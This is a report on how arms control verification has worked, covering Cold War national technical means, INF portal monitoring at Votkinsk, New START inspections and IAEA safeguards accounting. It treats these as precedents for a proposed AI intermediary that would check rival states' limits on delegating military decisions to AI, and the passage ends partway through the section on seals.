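# Neutral technical bodies in arms control as precedents for AI intermediaries

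## What do verifiers do between rivals, and what would an AI intermediary be asked to check?

Arms control verification means gathering evidence about what a state does and judging from it whether the state is keeping an agreement. Governments have organised this work in several ways since the late 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that pick up traces of nuclear explosions. Members of the Open Skies Treaty fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. The United States and the Soviet Union also watched each other with their own satellites and radars, which diplomats call national technical means (NTM). The IAEA and the CTBTO are neutral technical bodies, international organisations whose staff collect and analyse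 evidence on behalf of all parties. Under Open Skies and NTM, the parties do the watching themselves, without such a body.

Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into their decisions, and rivals could agree to limit how much they delegate to it. One proposed way to check such a limit is an AI intermediary, an AI system that two or more rivals accept to examine evidence they won't show each other and report an agreed result. No rival states are publicly known to use one, so arms control is the closest precedent its designers have.

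### Why rivals turn down limits they both want

Two states whose forces use AI to find targets and plan strikes would both be safer if neither let software launch an attack unaided. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. But involving a person slows the decision. A state that keeps to the limit while its rival secretly drops it will be slower in a crisis, and may lose forces before it can act. Each government therefore prefers mutual restraint to no restraint, but would rather have no restraint than be the only one restrained. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces.

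The refusal follows from simple arithmetic. Let B be a state's gain if its rival keeps the limit, L its loss if the rival cheats in secret, and p its estimate of the chance of secret cheating. Signing is better than having no agreement only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means p must be below B/(B + L). If the loss would be four times the gain, the state signs only when it puts the chance of cheating below one in five. In that case, two governments that both want the limit and intend to keep it will still refuse to sign if each puts the other's chance of cheating at one in four.

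Verification lowers p, but it also exposes a state to harm from whatever else the inspectors learn. If B is 10, L is 40 and inspections lower p to 0.05, the agreement is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5, before the state subtracts that harm. If it expects the inspectors to learn secrets worth 8, it refuses again, even though it wants the limit and the inspections work.

The two effects are hard to separate because the same observation often produces both. An inspector who counts missiles in their shelters learns where the shelters are. Anyone who checks a log to confirm that an officer approved every strike also learns how long approval takes and who can give it, which would help a rival plan a surprise attack. Restricting what the inspector sees protects these secrets but makes cheating easier. An intermediary could reduce this problem if both sides trusted it to examine the evidence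 and report only the conclusion. This is much of the reason a neutral technical body is appealing, and nearly all of the reason an AI intermediary is.

### The stages of verification

"Verification" covers several jobs, and different people may do them. Under a treaty that bans nuclear tests, for example, the first job is to collect evidence, such as a seismometer's recording of a tremor. Specialists then analyze the evidence by comparing signals from several stations, working out where the tremor began and how strong it was, and asking whether it looks more like an earthquake or an explosion. Next, somebody must judge compliance, which means deciding whether the event breaks the treaty and whether the evidence is strong enough to justify accusing a government. The last job is to respond, which may mean demanding an explanation, imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the treaty, or doing nothing.

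Technical skill counts for less at each step. Analysts can set their threshold low, which catches more cheating but raises more false alarms, or set it high and miss some cheating. They can calculate the effects of each setting, but they can't use instruments to measure how much a government fears being cheated or how much it fears a needless quarrel, and those fears determine which mistake is worse.

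Institutions differ in how much of this process they carry out. The CTBTO's staff collect and analyse data, but governments decide whether an event was a banned test. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of member states, which can find a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. With national technical means (NTM), a single government does everything, from taking the satellite photograph to making the accusation, so its rival has good reason to doubt the result.

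The designers of an AI intermediary would face the same choice. The system could provide analysis, such as "All forty decisions in the sample carry a valid human authorisation", or a judgement, such as "The state complies". A government might accept analysis from a machine but reject its judgement.

### Who does the checking

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sort inspectors by who employs them. Most commonly, the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for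 the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The parties can also use an existing body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA, founded in 1957, the task of checking members that had renounced nuclear weapons. The post calls inspectors from existing bodies "delegated", a term that does not refer here to delegating decisions to AI.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, kept by the university's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and institutional inspectors appeared in only 4.9 per cent of cases. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap partly to coordination, since two parties need only two inspection arrangements, one in each direction, while thirty parties inspecting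 one another would need 870. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

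These figures deserve some caution. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, at which about sixty arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. In a set of 99 mechanisms, a share of 4.9 per cent is at most four cases, so coding one or two cases differently would change the tenfold ratio considerably. Each treaty also supplies three mechanisms on average, so the 99 mechanisms are not 99 independent choices by governments.

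When only two rivals are involved, they have nearly always done the checking themselves, and a more careful count would probably show the same broad pattern. A neutral intermediary between Washington and Beijing, human or machine, would therefore be a departure from usual practice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find "strong historical precedent" for institutional inspectors, but they are considering a multilateral AI treaty.

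### What a delegation agreement would leave to check

A delegation agreement limits which decisions rival states or firms hand over to AI systems. In the hypothetical example used throughout, two states agree that a human must authorise any military decision on a list. The list might include firing a nuclear weapon, attacking the other side's early-warning satellites and launching a conventional strike on its territory.

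Somebody first has to write the list, and the two sides may interpret its entries differently. Nuclear command, control and communications is an obvious candidate for protection. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. A rule about "nuclear command systems" would therefore cover much more on the American side than on the Chinese side.

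The next difficulty is deciding what counts as authorising a strike. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has counted a human as "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise the specific targets it engages. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine does not wait for permission. Even under the stricter standard, an officer who approves whatever the screen proposes, three hundred times an hour, has authorised every strike. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, calls the underlying weakness automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he adds that leaders under stress are especially prone to it.

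The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets out a fuller standard. Decision-makers would have to know when an assessment comes from an AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and keep the authority and time to disregard it. This is closer to what people want from human control, but it is much harder to verify. Timestamps might show that an officer had nine seconds to consider an assessment, but not whether the officer did so.

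If the two states do settle their definitions, the verifier has to check both correctness (whether what a state declared is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything), as nuclear inspectors do. To test correctness, a verifier could compare the log of decisions with the log of authorisations and look for gaps. Completeness is harder to test, because examining the declared system, however closely, will not reveal a second, undeclared system that can strike without approval.

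Decisions as grave as a nuclear launch also hardly ever happen in peacetime, so a verifier would have too few past cases to sample. It would have to examine whether the system could act without a human, which means looking at software, wiring, procedures and the records of exercises. Armed forces guard few things more closely. An AI intermediary in this example would therefore have two quite different tasks, matching records and inspecting command systems, and the rivals would need it most for the second.

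### The commitments that exist

No pair of rivals has gone that far. Rivals have only declarations and a new diplomatic channel, with no agreed definitions or means of verification.

The closest written commitment dates from November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network points out that they did not define how the commitment should work in practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made similar statements, as have India and Pakistan.

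The statements differ in scope. The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which would include the intelligence a president sees. The US-China sentence covers only the decision itself, so an AI could assemble all the information a leader acts on without breaching it. Russia accepts human control as an important constraint but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

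That same month more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders met in Rome and on 16 July adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, a non-binding appeal to governments. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for each nuclear power to review how well its forces would withstand manipulation by AI.

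The governments' own talks have been about incidents. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit that followed, Xi and US President Donald Trump agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

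Governments choose what to share through a channel like this, so it offers reassurance more than verification, but it still raises the problem of secrecy. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

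Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and came close to the invented example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The understanding is loose. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" military operations at another, and a person can be "involved" in a decision without having the power to authorise it. China's state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump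 separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The November round of the official dialogue was a separate event, and it is unconfirmed whether it took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in China on 24 November, still described the round as due that month.

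Some of the agenda is public. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed more basic questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, and how quickly. It also called for consequences for a side that fails to report, but did not explain how the other side would detect the failure.

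## How did the Cold War superpowers check each other without a neutral body?

Washington and Moscow began limiting their long-range missiles in 1972 with no inspectors on each other's territory and no neutral body to weigh the evidence. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the preparations included intensive research into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The two governments settled on national technical means. Satellites photographed missile silos, shipyards and airfields. Radars tracked test missiles in flight, and antennas picked up the radio signals the missiles sent to their designers. The 1972 agreements use the phrase "national technical means" without defining it, so neither government had to describe what its sensors could do.

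### The bargain of 1972

On 26 May 1972, US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the *ABM Treaty* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) and Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation, 2021) contain the same three promises. Each side would check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in line with international law. Neither would interfere with such use of the other's sensors. Neither would deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification.

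According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had banned interference with another state's sensors. Each government gave up the option of blinding the other's satellites in return for protection of its own. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist writing together, credit the treaty with setting the precedent that such monitoring is acceptable. Because the treaty referred to international law, the ban protected satellites in orbit but not spy planes that entered the other side's airspace without permission.

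The promise not to conceal was narrow. It did not require either side to display its missiles or to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof. American negotiators saw the risk, and six days before the signing they stated for the record that they attached special importance to the rule where submarines were fitted out or berthed. The word "deliberate" also left room for argument, since a photograph of a covered berth does not show why it was covered. The two governments created a joint forum, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss such doubts.

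### Limits written for the sensors

Because neither side could look inside the other's weapons, the negotiators set limits on things their sensors could observe. The Interim Agreement covers launchers, which for land-based missiles meant concrete silos. A silo takes months to dig and is easy to photograph from orbit, whereas warheads sit out of sight under a missile's nose cone. The agreement bans starting any new fixed land-based launcher after 1 July 1972 and gives no permitted number, so each side had only to look for new construction. The official American summary listed 1,054 land-based missiles for the United States and "an estimated" 1,618 for the Soviet Union, operational or under construction, with the Soviet figure based on Washington's own count.

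The negotiators limited missile size in the same way. Bigger missiles need bigger silos, so they agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Satellite photographs later exposed a Soviet breach, a large radar far inland near Krasnoyarsk.

The United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be hard to verify under this approach, but the Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out. The United States could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

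During the 1970s both sides deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Counting silos no longer gave much idea of an arsenal's size, since one silo might hold one warhead or ten. The SALT II treaty, signed in Vienna in June 1979, therefore counted launchers by type. In the Federation of American Scientists' text of *SALT II* (1979), if either side has tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counts against the MIRV limits, whatever it holds. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, at most 820 of them on land. The treaty also counted every land-based launcher around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

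SALT II then capped the number of warheads on each existing type of missile at the highest number seen in tests. The cap was ten for the Soviet RS-20, six for the RS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed more than three on a Minuteman. The part of the missile that releases warheads manoeuvres before each release, and radar can track those manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre counted towards the limit even if no warhead was released, so neither side could practise twelve releases while dropping only ten warheads.

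For aircraft, the treaty required visible differences related to what the aircraft could do. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built on a bomber design, and it agreed to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force so that they were visibly unable to carry out a bomber's mission.

The 1991 START I treaty went further by counting every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. Its limits, in the text published by Equipo Nizkor, apply to warheads "attributed" to deployed missiles. If a type was attributed eight warheads, fifty deployed missiles of that type counted as 400 warheads, even if each carried only five. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this gave an upper limit on the warheads a state could deploy, but not necessarily the real total. The parties accepted a less accurate count because they could check it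 without opening a missile.

A delegation agreement could borrow the rule about types. If a state had ever tested a command system that launched weapons without human approval, every system of that type would count as able to do so. The rule worked for missiles because the other side's radars could follow a test across hundreds of kilometres of open sky, but a state could hide a software test indoors.

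### The rule on encrypted telemetry

Checking some of SALT II's limits required information that cameras could not supply. Each side could introduce one new type of light land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver) differed by more than 5 per cent from those of existing types. To estimate the weights, each side's analysts relied on the other's telemetry, the engineering measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. These included data on acceleration and fuel use, which the missile's designers also used.

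Either side could hide its telemetry by encrypting it, which the treaty did not ban outright. Each party could transmit test data however it liked, but could not deny the other side information "whenever such denial impedes verification". In principle this was a good compromise, because each state had to reveal the measurements relevant to the treaty and could keep the rest secret.

In practice, the testing state decided which measurements those were. To object, the other side would have to explain which data it was missing, and that would reveal which signals it could normally intercept and what it could learn from them, so it might well prefer to tolerate some encryption. The rule therefore worked best when the testing state was already inclined to cooperate, which made it a weak basis for verification between rivals.

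The United States never ratified SALT II, mainly because relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both sides nonetheless formally kept to its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

### Why the INF Treaty put people at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave the two sides three years to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also banned them from making new ones, and a production ban is much harder to check by satellite than a freeze on silos.

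The factory at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, made the difficulty worse. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the official American history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, inside similar railcars. According to the text printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the treaty allowed each side to keep making a missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one. One reliable difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, but satellites could not measure it inside a closed canister in a railcar.

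The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, which means watching everything that leaves a plant without going in. From July 1988 the resident American inspectors could patrol the factory's perimeter and check its exits around the clock. They could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile and scan the contents with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting the Americans use imaging equipment. Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a missile, have the end of its canister opened and look inside.

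Eight openings a year deter large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Suppose a plant ships 80 missiles a year and one of them is banned. Eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 are banned, the chance of finding at least one rises to about two in three. The X-ray scans mattered because they covered every suspect railcar rather than a sample.

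Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a private plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the United States opened the plant to monitoring for the sake of reciprocity. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the gates each week. At first the Soviet inspectors had only a tape measure and a fixed rod to check large loads against the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. American escorts went with them everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the American general in charge told the local press.

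Reciprocity made both sides careful, because either could answer obstruction at one gate with obstruction at the other. They still quarrelled over CargoScan, an X-ray scanner that the Americans could not use without Soviet approval. In early 1990, after the machine had been installed and tested, Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and operating procedures. When a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, they refused to let it go through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant watch in a building in the American compound while officials in both capitals argued.

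On 9 March the Soviet side announced that it was taking the railcar away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it photographed and used his right to have the canister opened. Two more railcars left that day without a scan, over American objections. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint so far about the treaty. A joint team of experts then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history.

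By then, the American inspectors had been at the gate for about twenty months without the instrument Washington considered essential. In the meantime they could use cruder methods, measuring railcars and opening canisters, so the dispute did not leave them without any check. An AI intermediary could face the same problem, because a state that must approve the machine inspecting it can delay the inspection by refusing approval.

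Portal monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, when the thirteen-year period set by the treaty expired. It had covered one plant in each country, so the portal inspectors would not have seen a missile assembled elsewhere. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a cruise missile and gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

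### New START, from full inspections to none

START I brought on-site inspection to long-range missiles, but the inspections ended when the treaty expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Unlike START I's warhead limit, the new one applied to actual warheads rather than attributed ones, so the warheads had to be counted. Rose Gottemoeller, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, said that inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on any missile they selected at random.

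Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, both countries used their full quota in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, or about five a day. Each had to notify the other, for example, whenever one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours. Twice a year they also exchanged figures for their whole forces. For March 2022, Russia reported 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, within the treaty's limits on both, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

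These measures reinforced one another. Each side was notified where the other's missiles were supposed to be, could check by satellite whether they were there, and could occasionally send inspectors to check what was on them. Without the inspections, the United States could still photograph Russian silos by satellite but could not count the warheads inside.

The New START arrangement broke down over about eight months. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped American inspectors from visiting its sites, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the US government reported to Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) described this as the first American accusation that Russia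 had breached the treaty. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, and by March the notifications had stopped too. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and adopted the countermeasures set out in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. The treaty therefore expired in February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limits.

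### Did watching build trust?

Diplomats often say that verification builds trust. The preamble to the ABM Treaty expresses a hope for "the strengthening of trust between States". In June 1989, at the opening of the American compound in Votkinsk, US Ambassador Jack Matlock told his hosts that "conscientious fulfillment of one treaty breeds trust" and helps settle other disputes.

The inspectors, by contrast, were skeptical. The Federation of American Scientists' history quotes Colonel George Connell, one of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, telling a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that "everything is suspect". The two governments were arguing over a railcar nine months after Matlock's speech.

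Verification can make an agreement worthwhile even for a state that trusts its rival very little. In the earlier example, a state gains 10 if its rival keeps the limit and loses 40 if the rival cheats in secret. Suppose the state thinks there is an even chance that its rival will try to cheat, but expects its sensors to catch nine in ten attempts early enough to respond, so that a detected attempt does it no harm. The agreement is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 3, and the state should sign. Without the sensors, but with the same chance of cheating, the agreement is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15. This result depends on early detection, which was a fair assumption for silos that took months to build.

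Some evidence supports Matlock. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. START I negotiators closely studied the experience at Votkinsk and Magna. But this may show only that both sides had learned that inspections were tolerable and did not reveal too much. Soviet policy also changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, which could explain both the inspections and the better relations. Years of routine inspections and thousands of notifications did not keep New START working once relations collapsed over Ukraine, which counts against the stronger claim.

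Detection has a better record. Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, which caught the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, although the record can't include violations that nobody detected. Detecting a suspected violation did not save the INF Treaty.

The sensors also served only the governments that owned them, which in 1972 meant the two superpowers. Allies and neutral countries without satellites had to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to release. Neither would release much, because sharp photographs would reveal how good their cameras were. When one superpower accused the other of cheating, outsiders had little independent means of judging the claim.

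National monitoring of AI would raise the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligence agencies among six possible ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It notes that a state may be able to use its agencies without the other side's cooperation, but third parties would find the results harder to verify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect governments to keep control of some monitoring of chips, electricity use and cloud services. They suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should protect such monitoring from obstruction, as the bilateral missile treaties did. A country without its own sources would still have to decide whose evidence to believe.

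## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use?

The IAEA uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors work for all its member states, and it publishes their overall conclusions every year. A government without spy satellites can turn to the agency for evidence about its neighbours' nuclear plants.

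How closely the agency checks a state depends on the type of agreement they have. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes three types. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises make voluntary offers, under which the agency picks plants to check from a list each state supplies. States outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan, accept safeguards only on particular items.

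American and Russian weapons are therefore outside the system. The IAEA is a good precedent for a neutral body whose technical findings many governments accept, but it has never been responsible for inspecting the forces of two nuclear-armed rivals.

### The state's declaration

The first evidence comes from the inspected state. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires each government to run its own system for accounting for nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the committee that designed these agreements in 1970 wanted a national organisation to lay the foundations for the international checks. In its guidance to governments, the IAEA still calls their declarations the basis of its verification work.

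The state first describes each plant to the agency, including its layout, the material it will handle and the route that material will take. Inspectors then visit and compare the building with the description. The agency divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, and the state sends the agency regular summaries.

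The rules allow some material to stay out of the ledgers. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover ore in a mine. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use the treaty permits, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency.

A state that wants to cheat can falsify the ledger. It can also borrow material from another plant for an inspection or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Inspectors therefore compare the ledger with records the operator keeps for other reasons. Records of a reactor's power output, for example, give a good idea of how much plutonium it has produced.

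### How much material matters, and how soon

A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA classifies uranium as "highly enriched" at 20 per cent or more.

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that material is missing.

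| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

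The detection goal in the first row is one month, but a government that had rehearsed the process could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts within three weeks, before an inspection timed to that goal revealed the loss. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly, which would give the inspectors a little longer. The agency may relax the goals for states that have accepted the wider checks it introduced in the 1990s.

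### Material unaccounted for

The central test of the accounts is a subtraction. Over a given period, usually a year,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

At a plant that handles whole fuel assemblies, the number counted should exactly match the number expected from the records. If a store starts with 40 assemblies, receives 10 and ships 8, it should end with 42. A count of 41 means that someone has made a mistake or taken an assembly.

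Reprocessing plants are harder to check. They dissolve used fuel in acid to separate the plutonium, which moves through the plant as a liquid and later as a powder. Some of it sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste. Every measurement also has an error, so subtracting the measured amount from the recorded amount almost never gives zero, even when everyone is honest.

The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. For a plant that handles 7,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is a standard deviation of 70 kg. Even if no plutonium has been diverted, the plant's accounts will show a shortfall or surplus of more than 70 kg in about one year in three.

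The agency has to choose how large a discrepancy will trigger an alarm. To keep false alarms at honest plants to no more than 5 per cent, it must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 115 kg when the standard deviation is 70 kg. But a real loss of 115 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the reported figure as to raise it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 230 kg, or nearly 29 significant quantities. If someone removed 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken any.

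Published estimates are similar. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation that put the smallest reliably detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho reprocessing plant at 246 kg a year. Lyman (2005) revisited it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of reprocessing, notes that the agency had once used this kind of figure as a realistic target for its accounting. The agency dropped the target from its criteria in 1991, and Lyman suspects that the change helped to hide how poor the method was.

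The 1 per cent benchmark dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even with an error of 0.3 per cent, the smallest detectable loss would be about 69 kg. The plant would have to cut its error to about 0.035 per cent to detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year's accounts.

Lyman also describes a plant at Tokai in Japan that made fuel from plutonium and, by 1994, had about 69 kg unaccounted for. The operator believed that the powder was stuck inside its equipment. Its instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15 per cent, or some 10 kg, so the agency could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work cabinets and recover the powder, but the operator refused until a pressure group in Washington made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million and more than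 two years reducing the discrepancy to under 10 kg.

The powder may well have been in the equipment all along, and nobody showed that any had been stolen. But the inspectors could neither clear the plant nor accuse it, and for years their uncertainty had no consequences for the operator.

A delegation agreement might avoid some of this trouble, because decisions in a military log can be counted, like fuel assemblies, while nuclear material dissolved in a tank of acid has to be measured. Each decision either has a matching human authorisation or lacks one, and the number of unmatched entries should be zero. Uncertainty returns if the verifier must also judge whether the officer really considered each decision.

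### How seals, cameras and frequent balances help

Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it, so they don't have to remeasure everything on every visit. The simplest seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with a body that carries a unique number and markings. Electronic seals continuously check the loop and log every opening. On the next visit, the inspectors examine the seal, the loop and the container itself, since a thief could cut into the container without touching the seal.

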